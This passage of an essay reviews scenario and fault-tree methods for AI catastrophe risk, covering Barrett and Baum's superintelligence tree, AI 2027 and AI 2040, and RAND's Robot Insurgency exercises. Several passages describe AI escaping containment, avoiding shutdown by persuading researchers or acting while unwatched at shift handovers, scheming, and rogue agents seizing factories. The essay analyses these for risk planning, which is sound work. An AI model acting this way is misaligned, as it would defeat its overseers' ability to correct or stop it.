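As an invented example, suppose a limited AI-enabled attack has a 30% chance of happening and, if it happens, there is a 40% chance that the government then withholds new models. The chance of both is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that companies withhold their models because they lack computing power. If the two routes are independent, the chance that the government or companies withhold the models is 12% + 10% − 1.2%, or 20.8%.

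The words "given A" are easy to forget. If the government's overall chance of restricting models, with or without an attack, is 15%, an analyst might multiply 0.30 by 0.15 and get 4.5%. That is far too low, because the attack makes the restriction likely. Engineers have made the same mistake with physical systems. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because nobody had kept their control cables apart. Failures that look independent can have one cause, and the same could be true of five AI monitors built from one model.

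Even without probabilities, an analyst can list the smallest combinations of events that are enough to produce the ending. NASA calls these minimal cut sets. Reduced to its main events, the example has three:

- an attack, a panicked ban, a Chinese decision to go secret, and a belief in a temporary lead
- companies withholding models on their own account, a Chinese decision to go secret, and a belief in a temporary lead
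- a nuclear power's fear that its arsenal will become useless

Each set of events also includes the means to attack and an order to strike that nobody stops. To rule out the ending, a government has to remove at least one event from every set. Preventing all AI-enabled attacks would leave two sets intact. Persuading China to keep its research open would deal with the first two but do nothing about the nuclear fear. A reliable check on that order would deal with all three, but it has little to do with AI policy as usually understood, and an analyst who had only read the outline forwards might never have considered it.

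NASA cautions that a fault tree covers only the causes its analyst judged realistic, and that finding a complete set of accident sequences generally requires reasoning forwards too. Working backwards keeps a scenario writer's attention on the ending, but the writer can find routes the backward search missed by starting from present facts and asking where they lead.

### Barrett and Baum's tree for superintelligence

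Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, applied the technique to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). They built a tree from the published literature. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has gained enough of an advantage to dominate the world. They consider only AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, starting from a "seed AI" that people build.

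This particular catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold. Superintelligence has to be possible by this route, somebody has to build the seed AI, and containment has to fail. On the other side of the tree, people must fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must not arrive at them by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

Most of the six conditions can come about in several ways, so requiring all six is less reassuring than it may sound. For example, people might build a seed AI from a new design or by copying a human brain in software. Barrett and Baum add a catch-all box, such as "other seed AI", wherever they suspect their list is incomplete. They also link each possible intervention to the events it might affect. A board that reviews risky research has a separate arrow to each type of seed AI, because it might be good at stopping a large dedicated project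 but useless against an AI that emerges from existing networks.

Barrett and Baum's most useful device is a gate labelled "AND/OR?", which they place where nobody knows how the causes combine. For example, developers might make an AI's goals safe before launch, or by correcting the AI as it improves. If either measure is enough, both must fail before the goals are unsafe, and the gate is an AND. If the AI needs both measures, one failure is enough, and the gate is an OR. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, but if each measure had an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals would be 4% with an AND gate and 36% with an OR gate.

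It is easy to confuse AND and OR gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the measures to contain the resulting superintelligence fail. Their next sentence describes an AI that improves itself *and* then escapes containment. They seem to mean the second version, since an AI that has improved itself but remains contained has not gained its advantage.

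The tree also depends heavily on how Barrett and Baum defined the ending. For their analysis, they assume that the existence of a superintelligence able to dominate humanity is not in itself a catastrophe. A world in which people are comfortable but powerless would therefore not count, although Kulveit and colleagues consider that loss of influence the disaster. The tree also leaves out the hot mess, in which the AI might do exactly what its government wants. Barrett and Baum expected to revise the model and offered it mainly as a foundation for later quantitative work.

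### Advice to AI companies in 2023

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for techniques that AI developers could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 and selected ten. They most strongly recommended organised lists of risks, the Delphi technique (a procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements) and matrices that rank risks by likelihood and severity.

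They also recommended scenario analysis, by which they meant forward scenarios. A company would combine driving forces such as technical breakthroughs, regulation and US-China relations, and examine each resulting future for risks. They wanted scenarios covering periods from a few months to several years, and separate ones for emergencies. Staff might suppose that someone has leaked a model or that one has escaped onto the internet, work out what follows, and write a response plan.

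They recommended the fishbone method for backward reasoning. The group writes an unwanted event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, draws a bone for each category of cause, and keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example, the event is a burst tyre. One cause is mismatched tyres, which were mismatched because somebody replaced an old tyre with a newer version. An AI company could put "the model avoids being shut down during a test" at the head. One bone might be the researchers, whom the model could talk out of shutting it down. Another might be the testing routine, which leaves the model unwatched when one shift hands over to the next.

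Koessler and Schuett were less enthusiastic about fault trees. They thought that, used alone, these might be too simple for catastrophic risks from AI, because a tree reduces everything to events that either happen or don't, arranged in straight lines. They admitted that the fishbone method has a similar weakness and can't represent feedback, such as competition between companies. The objection also applies to the worked example, in which American secrecy encourages Chinese secrecy, which encourages more American secrecy. A tree can't show this loop, but an author can split it into dated steps, such as American secrecy in 2028, a Chinese response in 2029 and a tighter American regime in 2030. This is clumsy, but it shows how many rounds of escalation the story needs and where one of the governments might have stopped.

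In 2023 Koessler and Schuett assumed that some companies already used some of these techniques, but could find no public information on whether any company had an organised list of catastrophic risks. They did not think borrowed methods would be enough and also wanted companies to test models directly for dangerous abilities.

### What people fail to notice in a tree

A tidy diagram can make it hard to notice what is missing from it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this by showing college students a chart of possible reasons a car won't start. They asked the students to suppose that this problem had delayed 100 trips and to estimate how many of the delays were due to each cause.

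The full chart had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Other students saw a chart with three of the six named branches removed and were not told about the change. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have counted those causes under "all other problems".

Students who saw a shortened chart moved only a small part of the missing branches' share to "all other problems" and most of it to the branches they could still see. The 93 students with the full chart put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Based on their answers, the figure should have risen to 46.8% for the 29 students whose chart lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, but it rose to 14.0%. For another 26 students, whose chart lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, it should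 have been 61.1% but was 22.7%.

The researchers repeated the test on garage mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience, who still underestimated the causes missing from their chart. Thirteen saw the full chart and 16 saw one without the starting system, ignition and mischief. The second group assigned 21.5% to "all other problems", but the first group's answers implied that it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues report that in another study, people who saw a pruned chart also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

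The groups were small, and the researchers compared people's estimates with those of other people, not with repair records. But the gaps are large, and a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, supports the general pattern. It found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

Car trouble is also a very familiar kind of failure. Both students and mechanics could have named a flat battery without a chart. Nobody has similar experience with wars caused by AI, so readers of a backward scenario are probably less likely to notice a missing branch. This makes catch-all boxes like Barrett and Baum's a weaker safeguard than they look, since people tend to put too little in a box for everything else. A better check is to give several people the same ending and have each draw a tree before seeing anyone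 else's.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. An author who draws the attack route in six boxes and the nuclear route in one makes the attack route seem more important to the reader, perhaps without meaning to.

### Common faults

Authors often mistake a helpful condition for a necessary one. In Barak's outline, job losses turn the public against AI before the attack. This makes a panicked ban more plausible, but a government could also panic when employment is full. Similarly, secrecy makes a mistaken belief in a temporary lead more likely, but two governments with fairly open programmes could also disagree about who was ahead. An author can test a condition by deleting it and checking whether the ending can still happen. If it can, the condition belongs in the story only as something that raises the odds, and a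 policy that removes it will reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

Another fault is to follow a single route, because the first explanation that works is satisfying and the author stops looking. Someone who traced the strike only to a temporary lead would recommend openness between laboratories and never consider the country that fears for its nuclear arsenal. Asking for at least one alternative at every step is tedious, and most of the alternatives will be weak, but it takes less effort than any other protection against the error the mechanics made.

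Authors also forget that people respond to events, including to the measures meant to protect them. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which stop most floods, so people feel safe and build on the flood plain. When a flood does get through, it destroys so much more that average yearly losses are higher than before. The remedies in the worked example could have a similar effect. If companies monitor their public models well, a careful terrorist will use a downloaded one, and a government that has come to rely on the monitoring may have neglected its other defences.

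The author can also find causes by considering how people would respond to events. The outline allows time between the American ban and the first strike for China to build a secret programme and for both sides to grow afraid. In those years allies would complain, companies would sue to sell their products, and some officials would propose talks. The author can have all of these responses fail but has to explain why, and those explanations are further causes that belong in the tree.

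## Writing the story forward and testing a policy in it

A chain of causes worked out backwards shows what must happen to reach the ending, but not that anyone would do it. Nobody in the story knows that a war is coming in 2035, so the author has to go through the events again in time order and ask at each step what these people would do, given what they know and want at that moment. If someone acts only because the plot requires it, the chain has a gap.

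In Barak's hot mess scenario, the secret Chinese programme looks natural when read backwards, because the Americans have hidden their best models and China follows, but it needs more explaining when read forwards. Once the American government bars new models from general release, customers around the world have to make do with older ones, and Chinese companies that give their models away have an excellent chance to win them over. Beijing would need a reason to stop those companies. Chinese leaders may have watched the attack in America and fear one at home. That would explain the decision, but it is a new cause and belongs in the tree with its own warning signs.

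Writing the story forward also tests the dates. If the American ban comes in 2033, both countries have about two years to build secret programmes impressive enough to provoke a war by the end of 2035. The author may have to move the ban earlier, and then check that the attack that prompted it is still believable with the models available that year.

No author can really forget the ending, so it helps to describe the situation on the day after the attack to a colleague who doesn't know the ending, and to ask what each government does next.

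### Writing without an ending in mind

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* (published in April 2025) forwards, one period at a time. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They later added a hopeful branch, which starts from roughly the same premises as the disastrous one and went through several versions. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers in a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

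The restart slightly complicates their statement that they weren't aiming at any particular ending. By the second draft they had seen where their assumptions led, and they may have steered towards the same ending without meaning to. Still, they were free to reach a different one, whereas the ending of a backward scenario is fixed from the start.

A passage set in mid-2026 shows what writing forwards adds. Chinese spies think they can steal the weights of the best model at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They can take the current model now, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain improving its security first. Given what they know, neither choice is obviously right. An author who only needed a theft for the plot would probably have skipped this dilemma, and so missed that the timing of a security upgrade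 might decide which model China gets.

The method becomes less reliable the further the story runs. Up to the end of 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and each of their judgements depends on the one before. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described.

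Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun about an event at which participants wrote short stories about the future under a time limit. Some, like him, wrote timelines with dated events starting in the present. Others described a day in somebody's life in 2035, which is easier because it doesn't require explaining how the world got there.

### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 essay from Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, uses forward writing to test policies. Someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. At each step the writer asks, "what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?"

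The world is in equilibrium if every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If a company could gain by breaking a rule and doesn't, the writer has to explain why in the story. Ignorance and failure to coordinate are both acceptable reasons. Tabletop exercises help because each player pursues the interests of one role and will usually spot an opening that a single writer missed.

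One reader objected in the comments that the equilibrium test fails when leaders act out of ego or whim, and gave American tariffs as an example. The rule allows for this if the writer states the whim. But a whim can explain almost anything, so a scenario in which a policy works only because of a president's good mood is weak evidence for the policy.

The essay lists six kinds of weakness that the test can expose. Some proposals lack substance. When someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" has to describe who decides what, they find that their only firm idea was approval of democracy. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. Retraining displaced office workers looks sensible if AI resembles earlier automation, but in a story where AI does all knowledge work, they would have to move into manual jobs. The writer then has to ask how many of those jobs are available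 and how long AI researchers would take to build robots that can do them too.

A policy can also name a goal without saying what to do after reaching it. The essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks "then what?" about beating China to AGI. If America had a year before China caught up, it could sabotage Chinese projects, lobby the United Nations for a ban on rivals, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy the economic growth until the year was over. Someone who wants America to win the race but can't choose among these options doesn't yet have a strategy.

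Hidden optimism is harder to see. People who propose an international agreement may forget that the signatories were racing each other the day before and will probably look for ways out. The essay recommends looking for such assumptions by asking what happens if alignment is much harder than expected, if the head of a company secretly wants to be a dictator, or if China has time to build its own chip industry. The remaining two weaknesses are inconsistency, a mistake the authors made themselves, and missing the important part of the problem.

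Their example of a policy that misses the point is legal liability for AI companies. In the scenario, it is 2027, and OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to do AI research 50 times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 is aligned. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but it gives up its lead if it shuts the system down. A 2026 law that made developers pay for harm might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it would not resolve this choice.

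The authors concede that someone who worries mainly about misuse could reply that, in a misuse scenario, courts survive long enough to make OpenBrain pay. They also concede that liability could be one modest part of a larger package, and that scrutiny works best on "grand plan" proposals. For a modest measure, they suggest finding a story in which it matters, then asking how likely that story is and how far the writer had to depart from the expected course of events to reach it.

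The verdict on a policy depends on the story. Liability does little in the race between OpenBrain and DeepCent, but in the hot mess, a company that expected to pay damages for a terrorist attack might screen its users more carefully, and the attack might fail. Passing the test doesn't prove much either. The authors compare it to requiring blueprints and cost estimates from a builder who bids for a contract. The documents weed out unrealistic bids, but supplying them isn't enough to earn the job.

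The same questions can be asked of a backward scenario if the author is willing to let the ending change. Suppose Congress makes the emergency ban on new models expire after a year. In the eleventh month, AI companies want to sell again, but the security agencies have had the best models to themselves, the government likes having the computing power, and few members of Congress want to be blamed for the next attack. Congress probably renews the ban, and the story continues towards war. A law that made the government justify the ban separately for each model would have a better chance of preventing the war. If the author had decided in advance that the war must happen, the test would be worthless, because neither version of the law could succeed.

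### A missing technology

The authors found the inconsistency while writing their next scenario, in which they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a "superhuman coder". When they reached that point, they realised that a robust agreement would need ways to check that neither side was cheating, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They went back and added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. They report that this also changed their present-day policy priorities.

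This is one case, reported by people who are promoting the method, and a good arms-control specialist could have raised the problem without a story. But putting dates on events helps expose this kind of mistake. People can discuss "a verified pause" in policy papers for years without asking when the equipment has to be ready. Although the story was written forward, the authors worked backwards at this point, adding an early event because a later one required it.

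### *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project published its finished scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. It sets out what its six authors think the world should do about superintelligence. They call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction".

In the story, AI companies in the late 2020s are racing towards superintelligence and would reach it in 2030. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop the race. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write both scenarios, explains how this works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither country trusts the other, so they control the chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and inspectors follow each new chip from the factory. Officials trace existing chips through customer records and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. The authors estimate that tracing would find 98.5% of existing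 chips.

AI companies have to publish their research, which lets firms in other countries catch up. Each government can also destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own in return, an arrangement the paper calls mutually assured compute destruction.

From the early 2030s the two countries together raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as good as the best human experts, keep these systems in guarded data centres, and set vast numbers of them to work on alignment. The economy roughly doubles every year. A "citizens' dividend" begins in 2033 at $25,000 a person, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

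The authors compare Plan A with four other courses, including Plan D, an all-out race, and Plan S, a long shutdown of AI development. They don't expect Plan A to happen. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), they put the chance of it or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo added that even Plan A would carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

#### How much came from the ending

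*AI 2040* starts mainly from a fixed policy, although it looks like backcasting. It presents the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. Alexander says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", but that every other country has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when it has reason to.

They also decided in advance that the plan would succeed, "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time". The exact date of superintelligence was chosen partly to suit the story. Alexander says it comes soon after the handover in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time.

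The approximate length of the slowdown has better support, because the reasons for it work forward from causes to effects. Agreements don't last. The last nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Better hardware and algorithms would eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous AI. These are all reasons to finish within a decade or two.

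*AI 2040* is therefore a forward scenario written with a chosen policy and a good outcome in view, though the team made at least one repair by working backwards. It is closer to Robinson's method than *AI 2027* was, but it began from a decision rather than from a worked-out final state, as Robinson did. Its happy ending is not evidence that governments will adopt the plan, and the scenario can be right or wrong only about what would follow if they did.

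### Objections and replies

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the scenario assumes politicians will adopt the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028. In that view, superintelligence is coming and AI policy is inseparable from rivalry with China, whereas most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also noticed that the scenario has no branch in which a president who thinks AI companies are too powerful takes them over. Doing so would be popular and, the reader believes, legal.

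Kokotajlo comes closest to an answer in tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news report that draws on the Washington Post. He expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and hopes that ideas like Plan A will be part of public debate by then. Panic would explain why a president might want something drastic, but not why it would be a treaty with China. The government in Barak's outline also panics, but it bans new models. Kokotajlo has since moved some way towards the critics. In the podcast interview, recorded in late July, he favoured America regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same. That approach would require convincing only one government at the start.

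Semafor's *View* likewise compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside politics and greed. Its writer did like the optimism about growth and asked Kokotajlo whether that might be a better sales pitch than fear. Kokotajlo said the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion.

Even two frightened governments might not agree on terms. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would be least willing to grant. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Kokotajlo argues that a deal is in America's interest because AI endangers the country that owns it. Unlike nuclear weapons, which rarely threaten their owner and are little use in domestic politics, a superintelligence could turn on its makers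 or help a president end democracy. The difference is real, but it will persuade only leaders who already accept the danger, so the first objection still applies.

The most detailed critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, concerns what happens after the signing. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. The critic thinks that countries about to place their economies at a rival's mercy would want better rules. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air, while the signal for destroying data centres would be a disputed judgement by experts.

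Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He added that even a loose arrangement is better than an unregulated race. That comparison of outcomes is reasonable, but it doesn't address the claim that countries would refuse to sign without rules.

The critic also doubts that China will feel it is falling behind. Kokotajlo accepts that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but notes that America would then have more. The critic also warns about surveillance, because auditing the data centres would give governments physical access to nearly all use of AI. Kokotajlo thinks the other plans are mostly worse on this. He adds that Plan A would still work acceptably without its ban on advanced open models and with far more private use.

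The critic also can't tell which parts of the story are forecasts and which are hopes. The international consortium, for example, keeps making wise decisions about matters such as when to pause. Under the scenario's own rule, these decisions are predictions because they are effects of the plan. They therefore need reasons, and "the most powerful countries bargained" is a weak one.

Another reader replied with a short scenario in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's online announcement. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on a new training dataset, and academics begin to suspect that its model has become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that a data centre in the ocean will harm fish. By the time the regulator makes any progress, rivals in Europe and America have copied the technique. Later tests suggest that the technique may make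 models more likely to scheme, but the president is busy with a war and an environmental conference. The reader, who would prefer to dismantle the chip industry, concludes that governments would control chips and factories much better than ideas.

A co-author replied that this would be a version of Plan S and "plausibly as good or better", but that a hidden stock of chips would give its owner a bigger advantage in a world with few other chips. The exchange shows why scenario scrutiny is useful, even though it reflects poorly on the plan. The plan was specific enough for a stranger to ask what would happen next, and the answer was a bureaucratic muddle that could arise without anyone in the story intending it.

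### What the detail costs

Discussing the economics of *AI 2040*, Pethokoukis (2026) proposes in *Superintelligence soon* that if one key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers may treat the whole scenario as absurd. As a general rule this is too harsh, because inspectors could trace chips just as well in an economy growing at 3% a year, though the citizens' dividend does depend on extraordinary growth. A reader can't easily tell which parts would still hold without the premise, and the scrutiny essay acknowledges this drawback. A story picks one path and doesn't show which details the argument depends on, or how sure its writers are of each, so debates can get stuck on minor details.

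Their remedy is footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements, which help only the readers who open them. In November 2025, seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The title had presumably made a stronger impression on readers than the notes had. Authors could also mark the few events on which a recommendation depends, so that critics like Pethokoukis could focus on those events.

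Scenarios take longer to read than principles, and notes add to the reading time. *AI 2040* has more than a dozen supplements, and it recommends a separate list of the main ideas for busy officials. The list saves time but leaves out the sequence of moves that tested the ideas, so officials have to trust that somebody tested them properly.

They also warn of illusory confidence. Someone who has written a concrete story may feel surer of it while still confused about the parts they glossed over, and people tend to rate events they can easily imagine as more likely. Outside reviewers can find the confused parts. One reader caught a footnote to *AI 2040* in which the world economy grows by "200x orders of magnitude", apparently meaning 200-fold, and the reader who raised the takeover of AI companies found an entire branch missing from the story. Both comments came after publication, although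 company experts and policymakers were consulted during the writing. Reviewers who share an author's premises will mostly find faults inside the story, so at least one should reject those premises. The Centre for Future Generations moved towards this by involving 20 outside experts.

The authors think anchoring on one path is perhaps the biggest risk, since even a best guess about the future may be unlikely. They advise choosing policies that would work in many plausible worlds and writing scenarios with different starting conditions. Branches that split late reduce this risk less. Both endings of *AI 2027* share nearly all their premises, so a policy that looks good in both may still fail if AI progress levels off. The Centre for Future Generations varied whether progress levels off and whether one actor or several control advanced AI.

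*AI 2040* includes alternative plans, but one of its authors says that he gave them less detail and ambiguous endings. The favoured plan was therefore tested hardest and described most vividly. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, observes that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and asks for a large set of competing scenarios. These would be most useful if supporters of the rival plans wrote them, since they have a reason to make their own plans succeed on paper and know where the difficulties are.

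## Running the exercise with officials

A scenario writer working alone has to guess what a president's advisers would say on the morning after an attack. Organizers of an exercise can instead gather people who have done that job, or might soon do it, and tell them about the attack. RAND has done this since the early 1990s with its "Day After" exercises, which first dealt with nuclear weapons and now deal with AI.

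### Nuclear crises in three steps

After the Soviet Union broke up, RAND did a study for the US Air Force on how the United States should respond as more states acquired nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the exercises RAND used. Teams of 6 to 12 people acted as presidential advisers, meeting just before the president joined them. They worked through three steps and wrote the president a decision memo at the end of each.

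The first step was set on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear situation, such as a new nuclear power threatening to use its weapons. The second was set on "the day after" someone used a nuclear weapon. In the last step, the team went back to "the day before", months or years ahead of the crisis, and chose policies that would make the scenario less likely or limit the damage.

The four scenarios were the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict between two South Asian states. In all, 239 people filled 345 places across the four series, because some took part more than once. They came from the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies, Congress, think tanks and the press. Thirty-nine were from RAND, including 27 of the 79 who played the Korean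 scenario.

The team had considered other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and long interviews would have taken too much time. They rejected a questionnaire because they had no way to draw a random sample, the answers would depend on the wording, and percentages would look more precise than they were. They also considered a game in which one group played the United States and another the new nuclear power. But each game might have developed differently, making the groups' recommendations hard to compare, and running the games would have distracted the researchers from watching the players.

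Millot and colleagues write that they "cannot and do not claim" statistical relevance for their findings. They believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington. This more modest claim is fair for a hand-picked group of this size, though it still depends on whom they invited.

The exercises were mostly about responding to nuclear use, yet many participants concluded that policy should concentrate on preventing such situations. Some wanted to examine "virtual abolition", in which the major powers would keep only a handful of nuclear weapons and would be in a stronger position to stop others from building them. Most participants found the chain of assumptions behind this hard to accept. But officials are unlikely to propose such a large change while drafting an immediate response to an attack, which suggests why the return to "the day before" is worth the time.

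### Growing alarm about cyberspace

In 1995 RAND used the format to study attacks on computer networks, which the Pentagon then called information warfare. The players faced a crisis set in 2000, in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia while communication and computer systems failed in the United States and elsewhere. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports that RAND ran the exercise six times between January and June with senior officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries, revising it as it went.

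The researchers looked for agreement on how serious the threat was and found none, but they noticed that opinion almost always moved towards greater concern during an exercise. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) report in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, a short summary of the work, that participants took the threat far more seriously as they learned and debated more.

This could simply be learning, since the subject was new and technical, and people who discover a real weakness ought to worry more about it. The researchers' own views had changed in the same way as they worked on the problem and found more difficulties that nobody had solved. But the exercise might have had this effect even if the threat had been small. The players worked through a story in which the attacks succeeded, and no group played a version in which engineers quickly fixed the fault. Molander and colleagues themselves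 thought that networks might develop adequate defences without much help from government.

An organiser could separate the two explanations, at least roughly, by giving some groups the same technical briefing without the crisis. If those groups became equally worried, the facts in the briefing probably caused the worry. Without such a comparison, a rise in concern is weak evidence about the threat.

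A related problem affects one of the main recommendations, which was to study a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a basic set of systems and rules that would keep the country functioning through an attack. Participants found the idea very attractive, but the organisers had put it into the exercise as a possible initiative. The participants' approval is some evidence for the idea, but weaker than if several groups had proposed it unprompted.

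### Robot Insurgency

RAND now runs a shorter version called "Day After AGI". Its designers expect the American government to make AGI policy mainly in response to crises rather than in advance, and they want officials to find out beforehand what information, tools and plans they would need in a crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each session lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. Players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. They represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate whoever holds it. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set in the near future, in a world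 like today's except where the script changes it.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who discuss whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

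The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have established that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players decide what to do now, and the facilitator asks them to critique their first response.

#### Who played

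| Run | Government principals | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The government columns include former officials, among them deputy secretaries from several administrations. The analysts came from RAND, universities and other think tanks. RAND counts 17 of the 50 players as current or former government people, and 11 of those 17 played in the fourth run. In the other three runs, most of the people deciding what the president should do were analysts, some of them junior. That matters to anyone who wants to know how officials would behave, though it doesn't make the analysts' ideas bad. Smith and colleagues don't compare the fourth group's answers with the others', which is a pity, because a difference would have been one of the more interesting results.

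#### Whom to blame

All four groups spent time on who had launched the attack, because the answer determined what they wanted to do. If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The first response would be hard to combine with the other two, which both needed China's help.

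Players predictably cared about attribution, since the script did not identify the culprit and they had to say how they would deal with the uncertainty. The more useful finding is that the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another, so acting on a wrong guess could prevent the right response. Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks, and a channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI that both governments would set up before they needed it.

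Uncertainty about further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive action, even when that action would itself be disruptive. This could be dangerous in a real crisis, because the advisers who know least might also be the most willing to escalate.

#### What to switch off

Every group wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure but doubted that the government could. The players did not know which systems were most at risk, who owned them, or whether anybody could turn off some without turning off everything. Lacking a better guide, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. They knew that emergency measures would cause economic and social harm, but could not say how much.

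In 1995, Molander and colleagues found broad agreement that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubt that it was possible in a crisis. Thirty years later, the players wanted to do it anyway. The earlier scenario involved a telephone network fault and the later one a car driving into a crowd, but the doubt about whether a shutdown is possible is much the same.

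#### Plans that nobody had written

The players wanted a plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down. They thought the United States had neither worked out such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. They also wanted backups for systems such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications the government needed to organise its response, so any plan would need a separate, secure way to communicate.

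In the second turn all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but weren't sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others worried that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed for recovery. They agreed only that the government would need to communicate well.

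The results are a long list of capabilities and plans, most for use after the AI has escaped. Notetakers recorded what players asked for and what their discussion implied they would need. RAND had designed the exercise to find missing capabilities and plans, so it was likely to find some. Players didn't have to pay for anything on the list or give up one item to get another.

RAND proposes making the next exercise more demanding. Players might receive the rapid attribution tool that earlier groups wished for, or a finished response plan to criticise. If a group with the tool still can't choose a response, the tool is probably less valuable than the earlier groups thought.

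#### The backward step

The return to "the day before" was a third of the original format, but it is optional in the AI series. Smith and colleagues say that facilitators ask for it in some runs, and they describe players working backwards on shutdown switches in only two of these four. In those two, the facilitators asked what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or reduce the damage.

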